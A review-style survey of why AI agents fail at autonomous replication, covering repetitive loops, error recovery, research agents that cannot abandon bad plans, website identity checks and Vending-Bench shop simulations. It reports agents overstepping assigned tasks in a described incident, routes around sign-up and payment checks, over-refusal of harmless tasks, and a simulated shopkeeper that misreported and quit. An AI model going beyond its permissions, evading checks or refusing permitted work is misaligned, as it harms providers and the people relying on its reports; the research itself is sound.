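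Dong and colleagues found in their audit that automatic checks also sometimes reject good work. Developers who use such a check to train agents may teach the agents to satisfy its quirks.

An agent replicating on its own would have no evaluator to run these checks. It would also have no grader to fool, so it would gain nothing from a server that gives stock replies, though it might still set one up out of a habit learned in training. The other three mechanisms would harm it directly, because it would keep spending money based on its own false record.

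## Repetitive loops and poor recovery from errors

An agent that notices a failed step still needs something else to try. Some agents repeat the step until the run ends, and others abandon the task. Newer models get past a failed command or a missing package far more often than GPT-4 did in 2023. There is much less evidence that they can tell when a whole plan is failing and start again, an ability that the definition of autonomous replication also requires.

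### How a loop forms

Suppose an agent tries to install a program, gets an error and runs the same command again. Both attempts are now part of the text the model uses to choose its next action. Language models learn from their training text to continue patterns, so a run of identical attempts makes another one more likely. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in models that write out long chains of reasoning. At the start of a loop, the probabilities for the next words looked ordinary, but as the same text recurred, the probability of repeating it kept rising.

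Errors can spread in a similar way even when no action repeats exactly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited mistake did not itself count as an error. The more errors a model saw in its own past answers, the less accurate it was at the hundredth turn. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and also found it in more realistic agent tests, including one set in an online shop.

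Making the model larger did not remove self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at the hundredth turn if their history was correct, but they still got worse as it contained more errors. Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

This may be less helpful to an agent than it sounds. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which could be why the errors had no effect. Ignoring earlier turns works for a running sum, where each turn needs only the latest total, but an agent repairing a server has to look back at its failures to know what it has already ruled out. The effect also seems to depend on how hard each step is, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models stayed accurate when they only had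 to add one to a counter.

A model may also repeat itself because it can't identify a useful next step. Suppose that, at some point in the training text, the writer makes progress 70% of the time and goes back to an earlier step 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the right next step from four wrong ones, it will split the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most probable single option, and at temperature 0 the model will choose it every time. Pipis and colleagues proved this for a simplified learner and reproduced the loops in small models trained to find paths through artificial networks. Real models are more complicated, but the explanation fits the finding that hard problems cause more loops. At temperature 0, one small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems from a maths contest and 13% of the easiest.

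Agents can also get into loops because they lose the record of what they have just done. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) count even one repeated tool call as a loop if it returns the same result as before. They took 300 records from runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and sampled its next action with and without the entry for its latest call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the entry and 48.8% without it.

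An agent can loop because its record lacks an entry showing that it has already done something. It can also loop because the record contains a long series of identical entries, which can set a pattern for it to continue.

### Trimming, sampling and detectors

This makes it hard to choose what a scaffold should cut from a long record. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason, but Chen and colleagues found that shortening the record increased loops. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, 57.3% when the scaffold summarised anything beyond about 4,000 tokens, and 64.7% when the limit was about 2,000. With a full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped the least of three Gemini models, but summarising nearly tripled its rate.

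Better summaries did not stop the looping. Qwen3-8B still looped in more than half of its runs when the summary listed every action it had tried. In a quarter of runs with summaries, it repeated a call even though that call was still in its record word for word.

Raising the temperature removed most loops in the models that Pipis and colleagues tested, but it did not make the models better at choosing the next step. The smaller ones therefore still produced much longer answers than the large model whose output they were trained on. On the artificial networks, a model at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, compared with about 25 for one that had learned the task perfectly. Variation in what an agent observes may also reduce looping. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent working on a mechanical puzzle looped less and succeeded more often with moderate noise in its observations.

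A scaffold can also detect loops and intervene. According to Chen and colleagues, the coding scaffold OpenHands marks an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Simple rules like this catch obvious loops, but some repetition is harmless. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, tried flagging any three nearly identical actions in a row, but the rule also caught ordinary scrolling. *TIDE* (2026) defines loops more narrowly. It counts a return to an earlier state as a loop only if the agent immediately repeats the circuit that led back there, so going back to try a new direction doesn't count.

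An agent can get stuck in a genuine loop and still complete its task. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) tested a model called Jev on three kinds of task and found repeated steps in 159 runs, of which 24 still succeeded. The study therefore treats repetition as a reason to bring in help, whereas Kinniment and colleagues treated it as a reason to end the run.

Chen and colleagues compared several remedies on the same tasks, in which Qwen3-8B had to solve problems through a sequence of tool calls:

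| Treatment of Qwen3-8B | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarised history only | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summaries, plus a prompt to reflect when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% |
| Summaries, plus a blocker for exact repeats | 46.7% | 25.3% |
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Summaries, after training that penalised repeats | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| Summaries, after training on the agent's own escapes | 6.1% | 25.9% |

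The blocker helped only a little because it did not change what the model proposed. In a separate check, in about 70% of tasks, Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made, with or without a blocker.

For the training in the last row, the team searched the agent's runs for loops that it had eventually left. They trained the model to prefer the first action that broke each loop over the repeated action. This required neither human labels nor knowing whether the run had succeeded. Average steps per task fell from 15 to fewer than 5.

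Yet Qwen3-8B solved hardly any more tasks than before, while the same training raised the success rates of the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by about seven percentage points. This is probably because breaking a loop helps only if the model can do something useful next, and the larger models more often could. In METR's patched GPT-4o runs, by contrast, removing one mistake revealed loops that it had hidden. In two other test environments, a version of the training with more varied examples reduced Qwen3-8B's loops but slightly lowered its already poor success rate.

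Training on long tasks should discourage loops too, since they waste steps, but it may not. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning over many turns left agents stuck in repetitive reasoning. An agent that almost never escapes a loop during training is rarely rewarded for escaping, so it has little to learn from.

### Whether newer agents loop less

The best direct comparison between model generations is now old. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR staff read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by an agent using OpenAI's o1. Repeating failed actions caused more than a third of the GPT-4 failures but only two of the o1 failures.

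Some of that improvement may have come from the scaffold. The GPT-4 agent proposed one command at a time, and the scaffold carried it out. The o1 agent proposed six, deliberately ignoring its current plan for three of them, and scored them all before choosing one. That scaffold would probably break many loops with any model. The o1 agent's failures also came on harder tasks, where other mistakes were more likely to end the run before the agent got stuck in a loop.

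Larger models also looped less in comparisons within model families. Pipis and colleagues found that at temperature 0, a Qwen reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the rates with summarised histories were 57.3% for Qwen3-8B and 38.5% for Qwen3-32B. These results are some evidence against the 2023 prediction that loops would not improve predictably with scale, though the larger models' rates, at more than a third, are still high.

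Loops remain common in weaker agents. *iOSWorld* flagged them in 60 of 119 failed runs by a Qwen model. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an unnamed model made the same call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its runs, often just before it gave up. More capable models loop less often, but their loops are still associated with failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others, although hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures.

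Stopping too soon has partly replaced looping. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task early, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long software projects, found premature stops in 15% of GPT-5.5's classified failures, the highest share of any agent in the study. GPT-5.5 also did the classifying, so this figure needs a human check. Agents that stop early and agents that loop share an underlying problem, which is that they don't find a better action, but stopping early will look more sensible in a table of failures.

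*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests more directly whether agents can escape a loop. It places an agent in a run that already contains several identical failures, up to six, and records whether the agent tries something else. Running this test on successive models with the same scaffold would separate improvements in the models from improvements in the scaffold.

### Recovering from a failed step

Local recovery means getting past a failed step while keeping the plan, and most of the visible progress has been of this kind. METR's staff describe a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to correct a Python file. It put new code in the wrong place, then tried several times to fix the file with a text-editing command, but each attempt left indentation errors or duplicate code. It finally succeeded by rewriting the whole file. During the same task, an earlier GPT-4 model introduced a stray backslash into a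 file and never managed to fix it.

Errors can do harm even when agents recover from most of them. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), agents built on leading models controlled robots directly and recovered from 57.7% of their local failures by the end of the run. They completed 75.1% of runs with no such failures, but only 40.3% of those with one or two. Part of this gap must be due to some tasks being harder, and a robot that drops an object faces different problems from an agent whose command fails.

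An agent can also fix a symptom and leave its cause in place. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes and attributed 65% of those made in carrying out actions to something that had gone wrong earlier. For example, an agent that has copied a model to the wrong server can fix every error it sees there without getting any closer to its goal.

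Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem to recover less well. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) concludes that current agents of this kind rarely try to restore an earlier working state on their own, and often fail when they do. They completed more tasks when given an accurate recovery procedure. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests whether agents struggle to notice problems or to repair them. It returns agents to states from their own failed runs without telling them that anything is wrong, then scores separately whether they recognise a problem and whether they complete the task.

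### Abandoning a bad plan

Strategic recovery means giving up an approach that is not working and choosing another. It is harder to study because an agent can follow a hopeless plan for days without getting an error message. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents enough time and money to make the difference visible.

The two research questions came from separate papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model of tabular data had changed in character. The scientists who had spent months on each question agreed to grade the results as conference reviewers.

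Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 with a high level of reasoning, in a scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for GPUs, a Linux machine and access to the open web. It could start subagents, including one that reviewed its drafts, and could check its remaining time and money at any moment. The sixth day was an extension, which the team granted after both agents had finished their papers but their own reviewer still rated them below the bar for acceptance.

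The two agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, one of them found and fixed the fault. The team repaired a bug in OpenClaw but gave no other technical help. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but neither agent did.

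Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the data paper scored 1. The graders found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own first attempts, but the problems began when those ideas produced poor results.

The persona agent had planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The data agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, using experiments too small to be conclusive. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work, which Viet Nguyen, the scientist who graded it, called "a huge leap".

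Warnings that their work was poor did not make either agent change direction. Their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance and raised many of the criticisms that the scientists later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have given the question to a new subagent with no record of the failed approach to imitate, but they rarely used subagents to start again.

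The persona agent also used only a little over a third of its model budget, and the data agent only about 40%. One of them declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents are bad at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

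A second experiment shows that underspending was not the main problem. The team gave the data question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, and set the scaffold to restart the agent whenever it stopped with resources left. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money on small tests and began to scale up a promising method only when little money was left. It found a better dataset than the first agent did, but its experiments were still too small and its paper made no new contribution.

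More reasoning did not improve backtracking either. In trial runs with reasoning off, Opus 4.8 wrote worse papers and read less of the literature, but the main failures were the same. Reasoning did stop earlier mistakes from affecting the Qwen3 models' later answers in a running sum, but there the method was fixed and each answer was easy to compute afresh, whereas a researcher whose method is failing has to invent a new one.

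The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using logs from the trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the research agents had, and none of the changes addressed the basic problems.

This evidence comes from only five runs on two questions, and the original authors graded only the two main papers. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also could not decline to produce a paper, which may have encouraged the data agent to present its failures as a finding. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team disagrees about whether to call the problem a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon a settled belief. But the same failures appeared with two models and two scaffolds. The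 team also cites an Epoch AI test in which leading models kept notes while playing a complex board game and did not improve over 30 attempts.

For autonomous replication, the study is evidence about how agents use resources but not about whether they can acquire them, because the team supplied the money, machines and credentials. An agent on its own would have to earn its budget first, and a mistaken plan could use up the money for its next server bill. It might get clearer feedback than a researcher does, since it would have no income if its business had no customers. But the research agents also had clear feedback, and they mostly made small adjustments.

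### When persistence goes too far

Instead of looping or giving up, an agent may get past an obstacle by doing something it isn't permitted to do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face went beyond their assigned tasks, usually after being given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and some recognised that they were doing so.

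An agent given an impossible task can repeat itself, stop and report that it failed, or look for a way around the rules. Training that reduces loops and early stopping makes the first two less likely, so more persistent agents could overreach more often unless developers also reward them for stopping when they should. OpenAI has linked some of GPT-5.6 Sol's objectionable actions to its greater persistence. It is less clear whether training caused the behaviour in the July incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine, after incidents like this one, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

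Agents that get stuck do not always overreach. Kirgis and colleagues looked for cheating in their two main runs and found no significant cases. As the agents' first ideas failed, they dropped the more marketable claims and reported negative results. One reason may be that a negative result was an acceptable way to finish a research paper, while an agent told to break into a system has no similar way to finish. Giving agents an honest way to end a failed task might therefore prevent some overreach, but nobody has tested this by giving the option to some agents and not others.

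Overreach also makes recovery harder to measure. Suppose a provider refuses to give an agent a second server, and the agent starts one through another customer's account. A test that records only whether the agent got past the refusal would count this as a successful recovery. Anyone deciding whether to trust the agent with a company's accounts also needs to know whether it had permission to do what it did.

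## Websites, accounts and identity checks

In the phishing run of METR's pilot, GPT-4-delegate gave up at one hosting company's security check and kept clicking the wrong element on another company's site. The wrong clicks show that the agent was weak, and better models should make fewer of them. The security check may simply have been working as intended, and a company that wants to keep out automated customers can keep its check indefinitely.

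### How an agent uses a web page

An agent can work from the text of a web page or from a picture of it. With text, the scaffold gets a list of the page's elements, such as links, buttons and input boxes, from the browser and labels each one. The model replies with an instruction to click or type into one of them. With a picture, the scaffold sends a screenshot, and the model replies with the coordinates of a point to click. Recent agents often combine the two methods, according to *ClawBench*, a test of everyday online tasks (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

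An agent that relies on text can miss anything that appears only in an image. It may also find several buttons with the same label and have no way to tell which one it needs. An agent that relies on screenshots sees only the part of the page that is on the screen, and it has to click or tap in the right place. Dong and colleagues give the example of AppAgent, a system that operates phones, which can identify the right element and still miss it by a small distance.

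Models have become much better at finding the right place to click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right element on a screen, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, an agent that had to make ten such clicks without a miss would succeed about 47% of the time with the newer model and 7% with the older one. Real agents should do better, because they can often see that a click did nothing and try again.

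An agent can miss a button it has located correctly if the page changes before it clicks. In one booking task from *OSWorld 2.0*, a promotional pop-up kept moving around the page. The close button was visible in the screenshot, but the pop-up had moved by the time the agent clicked.

Forms cause less obvious trouble. Suppose an agent fills in a sign-up form correctly but leaves out the country code that the site requires in the phone number. The site keeps the "Continue" button grey and shows a short message under the phone box. An agent using screenshots may have scrolled past the message, while one using text may read it but not learn that the button is inactive. When the agent clicks the button, nothing happens, and it has no error to diagnose. Even after creating an account, the agent can lose access to it. If the scaffold opens a fresh browser for the next stage, the agent must log in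 again, and it may not have saved the password.

Some agents avoid the visible page by running code that changes the files or data behind it. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 used 78% of its budget this way, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between code and the visible interface. Running code is quick but can break things. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Opus 4.7 left the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals.

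### Two scores from OSWorld 2.0

A few months after the original study, in which the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. It would be easy to conclude that agents had more than tripled their success rate over the summer, but the two numbers measure different things:

| | Original study | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
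| Version of the test | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| Tasks | All 108 | Only those that work without internet access |
| What the score measures | Share of tasks fully completed | Average partial credit |
| Score | 20.6% | 72.6% |

The scoring makes the most difference. An agent could average 72.6% by earning that much partial credit on every task without finishing any, or by finishing 72.6% of the tasks and earning nothing on the rest, so OpenAI's figure is compatible with any completion rate from zero to 72.6%. In the original study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial scores, 49.5% and 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%.

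Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% is a fairer comparison with Astra's 72.6%, though the tasks and the version still differ. The safest comparison is within OpenAI's own results, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same subset. These results suggest Astra is only slightly better than the other leading models at this work. It is much faster than Sol, taking roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with roughly 75 for Sol.

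An agent's tools can also affect its score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave its agent a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, whereas most of the official baselines work only through the visible interface. An agent with the added command line may score higher without being better at using websites.

### What the agents got wrong

*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to poor handling of information rather than an inability to click or type. The agents lost track of constraints stated in the instructions, such as a required file format, and overlooked messages that arrived while they were working. In a visa-related task, the weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of asking the user for missing financial evidence. They also submitted work without checking it. The agents in the study spent less than 7% of their budget on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

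Most of these errors could easily make a sign-up fail. For example, if an agent guesses a billing address instead of asking for one, the provider may reject the application.

The claim that agents have mastered the basics needs some qualification. The researchers read through runs to identify these failures but did not count how many runs each one caused to fail. Their comparison with people also suggests that agents still struggle with basic perception. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard. The researchers link this gap to tasks that require quick reactions or a visual check of the result. Similarly, METR found that time horizons are far shorter when an agent operates a computer by sight.

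The benchmark hosts its own websites, so the agents in these runs also faced no real defences against automation. When a task required the user's authorisation, a simulated user could give it. A low score is therefore due much more to the agent and its scaffold than to barriers on the sites.

### Tests on live websites

*ClawBench* tests agents against the real defences of 144 live websites, with 153 tasks such as making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs. Zhang and colleagues let each agent work on the real site, but their software intercepted the final request that would have placed the order or sent the application. They tested eight models with the same scaffold, OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks, while Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. All eight failed the same 68 tasks (44%). These models are now several months old,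 so current ones may do better.

A person had completed every task in the same recording environment, so the low scores are not due to impossible tasks. But this doesn't show that the agents were incompetent, because websites' defences are meant to block agents and let people through, even in the same browser.

Zhang and colleagues found that anti-bot and verification systems frequently blocked the agents, and that many failed runs turned into unproductive loops, including repeated attempts to get past such a block. Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 64 tool calls in successful runs and 120 in failed ones. A site can block an agent, which then wastes its remaining time because it doesn't recognise that it can't get through.

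Other agents stopped when nothing was blocking them. For six of the eight models, many failed runs reached the final confirmation step but never submitted the request. Some agents refused harmless tasks because of their safety training. GPT-5.4 made only 13 tool calls per task on average, and 85 of its 153 runs ended because the agent quit. Its low score is poor evidence that it can't use websites, because it often made little effort to complete the task.

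The success rate doesn't separate these causes, because an agent generally failed a task whether it entered the wrong details, gave up early or met an outside block that kept it from finishing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top-scoring model, also judged the results. Human reviewers gave it a similar score (34.6%) and gave GPT-5.4 8.5%, slightly more than Claude had, so the judge's preferences don't explain the gap between the two models.

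Neither *ClawBench* nor *CAP* (2026) measures how agents fare against the checks most likely to stop them from renting a server. Zhang and colleagues removed tasks from *ClawBench* that required a code sent to a phone, a government identity document, or a payment they could not safely intercept. In the purchases they kept, the order never reached the company, so no bank or fraud team could reject it. *CAP*, which has 420 tasks on 108 live websites, excludes real-money transactions and anything that depends on private data tied to an account. These limits are sensible, because without them agents would spend money and send applications to strangers.

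### Checks on ability and checks on possession

Sites use several kinds of obstacle to keep out automated or dishonest customers, and a more capable model would not help equally with all of them:

| Obstacle | What the customer has to provide | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Image puzzle | An answer that people find easy and software finds hard | Mainly ability |
| Phone verification | A code sent to the customer's number | Possession of a phone number |
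| Payment card | A card that the bank will accept | Possession of an account and money |
| Identity check | An official document, sometimes with a photograph of the holder | Being a particular person |

An image puzzle tests perception, so it should become less effective as models improve. The other three checks depend on what the customer has or is. An agent with no bank account faces the same obstacle at a payment page however capable it is. It could ask a person for help, but then it would no longer be acquiring resources unaided. If it deceived somebody instead, it would be committing fraud against a company that is looking for fraud.

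Companies that sell computing power collect a wide range of customer information, some of it for billing, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through these companies. At the start of 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal was not about software agents, but this kind of check would also stop an agent that has no legal identity.

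### The case that the remaining obstacles lie in the world

Some people think such checks are now the main obstacle to agents getting their own resources. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that Wen, a founder, argues intelligence was never the bottleneck. He says a person still has to hand over credentials, sign in or approve the payment whenever an agent rents a server or buys a domain name. Wen has a commercial interest in describing the problem this way, because he is building a system in which agents cover their own costs, but his description of how sign-ups work is broadly right.

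Results from RepliBench, AISI's replication suite, provide some evidence that identity checks hinder agents. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, an article in Romanian, reports that the models in the first evaluation could start cloud resources but struggled with identity checks. They also had difficulty producing stable installations, which identity checks don't explain. Playtech adds that the results describe the models tested at the time and don't guarantee that later models will have the same limits.

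More generally, as agents make fewer mistakes, obstacles that don't depend on skill cause a growing share of their failures. If agents could fill in every form perfectly, all of their remaining sign-up failures would come from checks. Sites can also respond to better agents by asking for more proof, whereas badly designed forms don't get harder as agents learn to fill them in.

### The reply that an agent may not need to sign up

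Agents may not need to pass identity checks themselves, because people may give them the accounts and money they lack. An assistant that books travel or manages a company's servers needs access to its user's accounts, and Playtech notes that resources supplied by people can remove some of the obstacles that agents met in testing. A criminal could deliberately set up an account for an agent, and a careless user could leave an agent with a payment card and no spending limit. Both agents would have had help, so neither would meet the strictest definition of autonomous replication. But once the account exists, someone has already passed the provider's check on new customers, and what the agent does next depends mostly on its own ability.

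Albeu, an Albanian news site, reports that renting a server usually requires a means of payment but requires proof of identity only in some cases. An agent may therefore find a seller that doesn't check identity, but it still has to get money and a way to pay.

An agent that already works inside an AI company doesn't need to become a customer to get computing power, because the servers and software are ready. Matthew Gray, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment already set up to run powerful models, according to Albeu. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that sceptics doubt a rogue model could obtain enough computing power, and that Anthropic replies that the model need not rent any.

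Provider checks are likely to be most effective against copies of the most capable models and least effective against small ones. Few customers need enough hardware to run the largest models efficiently, and *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers could therefore examine these customers as closely as some other industries examine theirs. Smaller models can run on much less powerful hardware. In an experiment that Playtech describes, Anthropic ran a model across 15 cheap television devices, though slowly. However, small models are less likely to be able to earn money or repair their own servers.

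So checks may well be the main barrier for a capable agent that has no accounts and has to buy its computing power openly. They are much less likely to be the main barrier for an agent that starts with somebody else's accounts, because those accounts have already passed most of the checks.

### Separating a weak agent from a working defence

An evaluator can give an agent the same task, such as renting a server and putting a file on it, with and without credentials to find out whether signing up is harder than the rest of the task. The agent either starts in a funded account or has to open one itself. A much lower success rate without credentials shows that signing up is the hard part, but it doesn't show whether the agent failed at the sign-up form or the identity check.

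A third condition would separate these causes. The evaluator could build a copy of the sign-up site with the checks switched off, so that the agent only has to fill in the form. Here are invented results for two agents:

| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Account supplied | 80% | 20% |
| Agent must sign up, checks off | 60% | 5% |
| Agent must sign up, checks on | 6% | 4% |

With the checks on, Agent A succeeds 6% of the time and Agent B 4%. Removing the checks would raise Agent A's success rate to 60%, but Agent B's only to 5%. The checks stop Agent A in most of its attempts, whereas Agent B fails mainly because it can hardly use the site or the server. A more capable successor to Agent B might do far better even if the checks stayed the same.

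If Agent A never made a mistake on the form, we estimate that its final success rate would rise only from 6% to 8%. It succeeds 80% of the time with an account and 60% when it has to fill in the form, so it gets through the form about 75% of the time. It then passes the checks in about 10% of cases (6% divided by 60%). This estimate assumes that the stages are independent, which may be wrong, since an agent that fills in a form clumsily could also be more likely to trigger the site's checks.

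The evaluator would need the provider's agreement and should use accounts and payment details created for the test. Each run should start with a fresh account, so that one flagged attempt doesn't affect the next. Having people attempt the task in the same browser with the same details would also help. If the site stops them too, the check isn't distinguishing people from agents, and the agent's failure is weak evidence that it lacks skill.

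Refusals belong in a separate column, as do runs in which the agent gives up before anything has stopped it. The evaluator also needs to look at what the agent did when it met the check, because getting a server by going around a check shows something different from being accepted by the provider as a customer. *OSWorld 2.0* found that, in 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, mainly when they met obstacles.

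Some newer agents may fail because they don't try to get around a website's checks. OpenAI reports that in an internal test, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a refusal by the system that reviews its actions, even when it had no other way to complete the task. If Astra treats a website's checks the same way, it will stop at the sign-up page, and its score will be very weak evidence of whether it could have got further.

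METR supplied credentials for most of the tasks in its pilot and did not repeat those tasks without them, so the results can't show how much of the difficulty comes from opening accounts.

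## Losing track over long runs

An agent that has an account still needs an income to keep its server running. Running a small shop is a good test of whether it can earn one, because no single step is difficult. The agent orders goods, sets prices and pays its bills, and repeats this for months. Since 2025 several teams have built simulated shops for agents, and Anthropic has let Claude run a real one. In early tests, agents often lost money or stopped trading. The best ones now make a steady profit, but in one recent simulation, people with no experience of online selling made more than three times as much as the best agent.

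### A vending machine and $500

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to keep the machine. It found wholesalers with a search engine and ordered from them by email, and a language model wrote the replies using information about real suppliers. The goods reached a storeroom a few days later. To fill the machine, collect cash or change prices, the agent had to instruct a subagent that stood in for a person at the machine. A formula calculated daily sales from the prices, product range, weather and date.

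The model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its record, a little over 20,000 words. It could save older information in a notepad or two kinds of database. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs. One person who knew nothing about the task beforehand also played it once, for five hours, through a chat interface.

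| Who ran the machine | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made by far the most money on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. It increased its net worth in three of five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. Even in its most profitable run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, although it already had stock in the storeroom.

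The person's score is a weak baseline because it comes from a single run. That run lasted 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's longest lasted 222, so the person had much less time to earn money. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, which is plausible but untested.

Daily tool use also fell over time for every model, and fell sharply after about 120 days. Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 fee for GPT-4o mini, which should have made the business easier to run. The model sold no more than before, because it tended to wait for the next day repeatedly instead of trying to sell anything.

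### One run that never recovered

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days, and it went wrong when Sonnet misjudged when a delivery would arrive. When an agent places an order, the supplier sends an expected arrival date. Sonnet assumed the goods were in the storeroom on the morning of that date, but deliveries could come later in the day, and the agent got a separate email when they arrived. Sonnet told the subagent to fill the machine, and the subagent reported an error because there was nothing to put in it.

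Sonnet could have solved the problem by waiting for the second email, but it concluded that the system had failed. It also believed that the business would go bankrupt after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days without paying the fee. It looked for a support team that did not exist, wrote to an imagined executive team, and announced that it was closing the business. The $2 fee was still being charged to its account, so Sonnet reported it to the FBI as a financial crime.

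Sonnet still had $476 by its own count. The scaffold kept prompting it to continue, but it replied that the business was dead and that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. It never went back to selling, and the run ended at message 1,076.

The later steps make more sense given the first mistake, because somebody who really had closed a business would be right to object to further charges. But Sonnet never went back to check whether the delivery had arrived. Its record also filled up with its own alarmed messages, which may have made further alarmed messages more likely, much as repeating an action in a loop makes another repetition more likely.

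Other models made the same mistake about deliveries and then failed in different ways. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini described its tool calls in ordinary text instead of making them. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed the supplier every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second.

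Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover from a similar breakdown. It had declared the business a failure, but hundreds of messages later it reread a delivery email and noticed that the date was after its failed attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales. The breakdown had continued even though the agent had already seen this email.

### What a full memory does not explain

Once a model's memory is full, each new message pushes out an old one, but this loss does not seem to explain the breakdowns. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's memory filled with the average day on which its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. Sonnet's memory filled on day 51, but it kept selling until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its memory filled on day 32.

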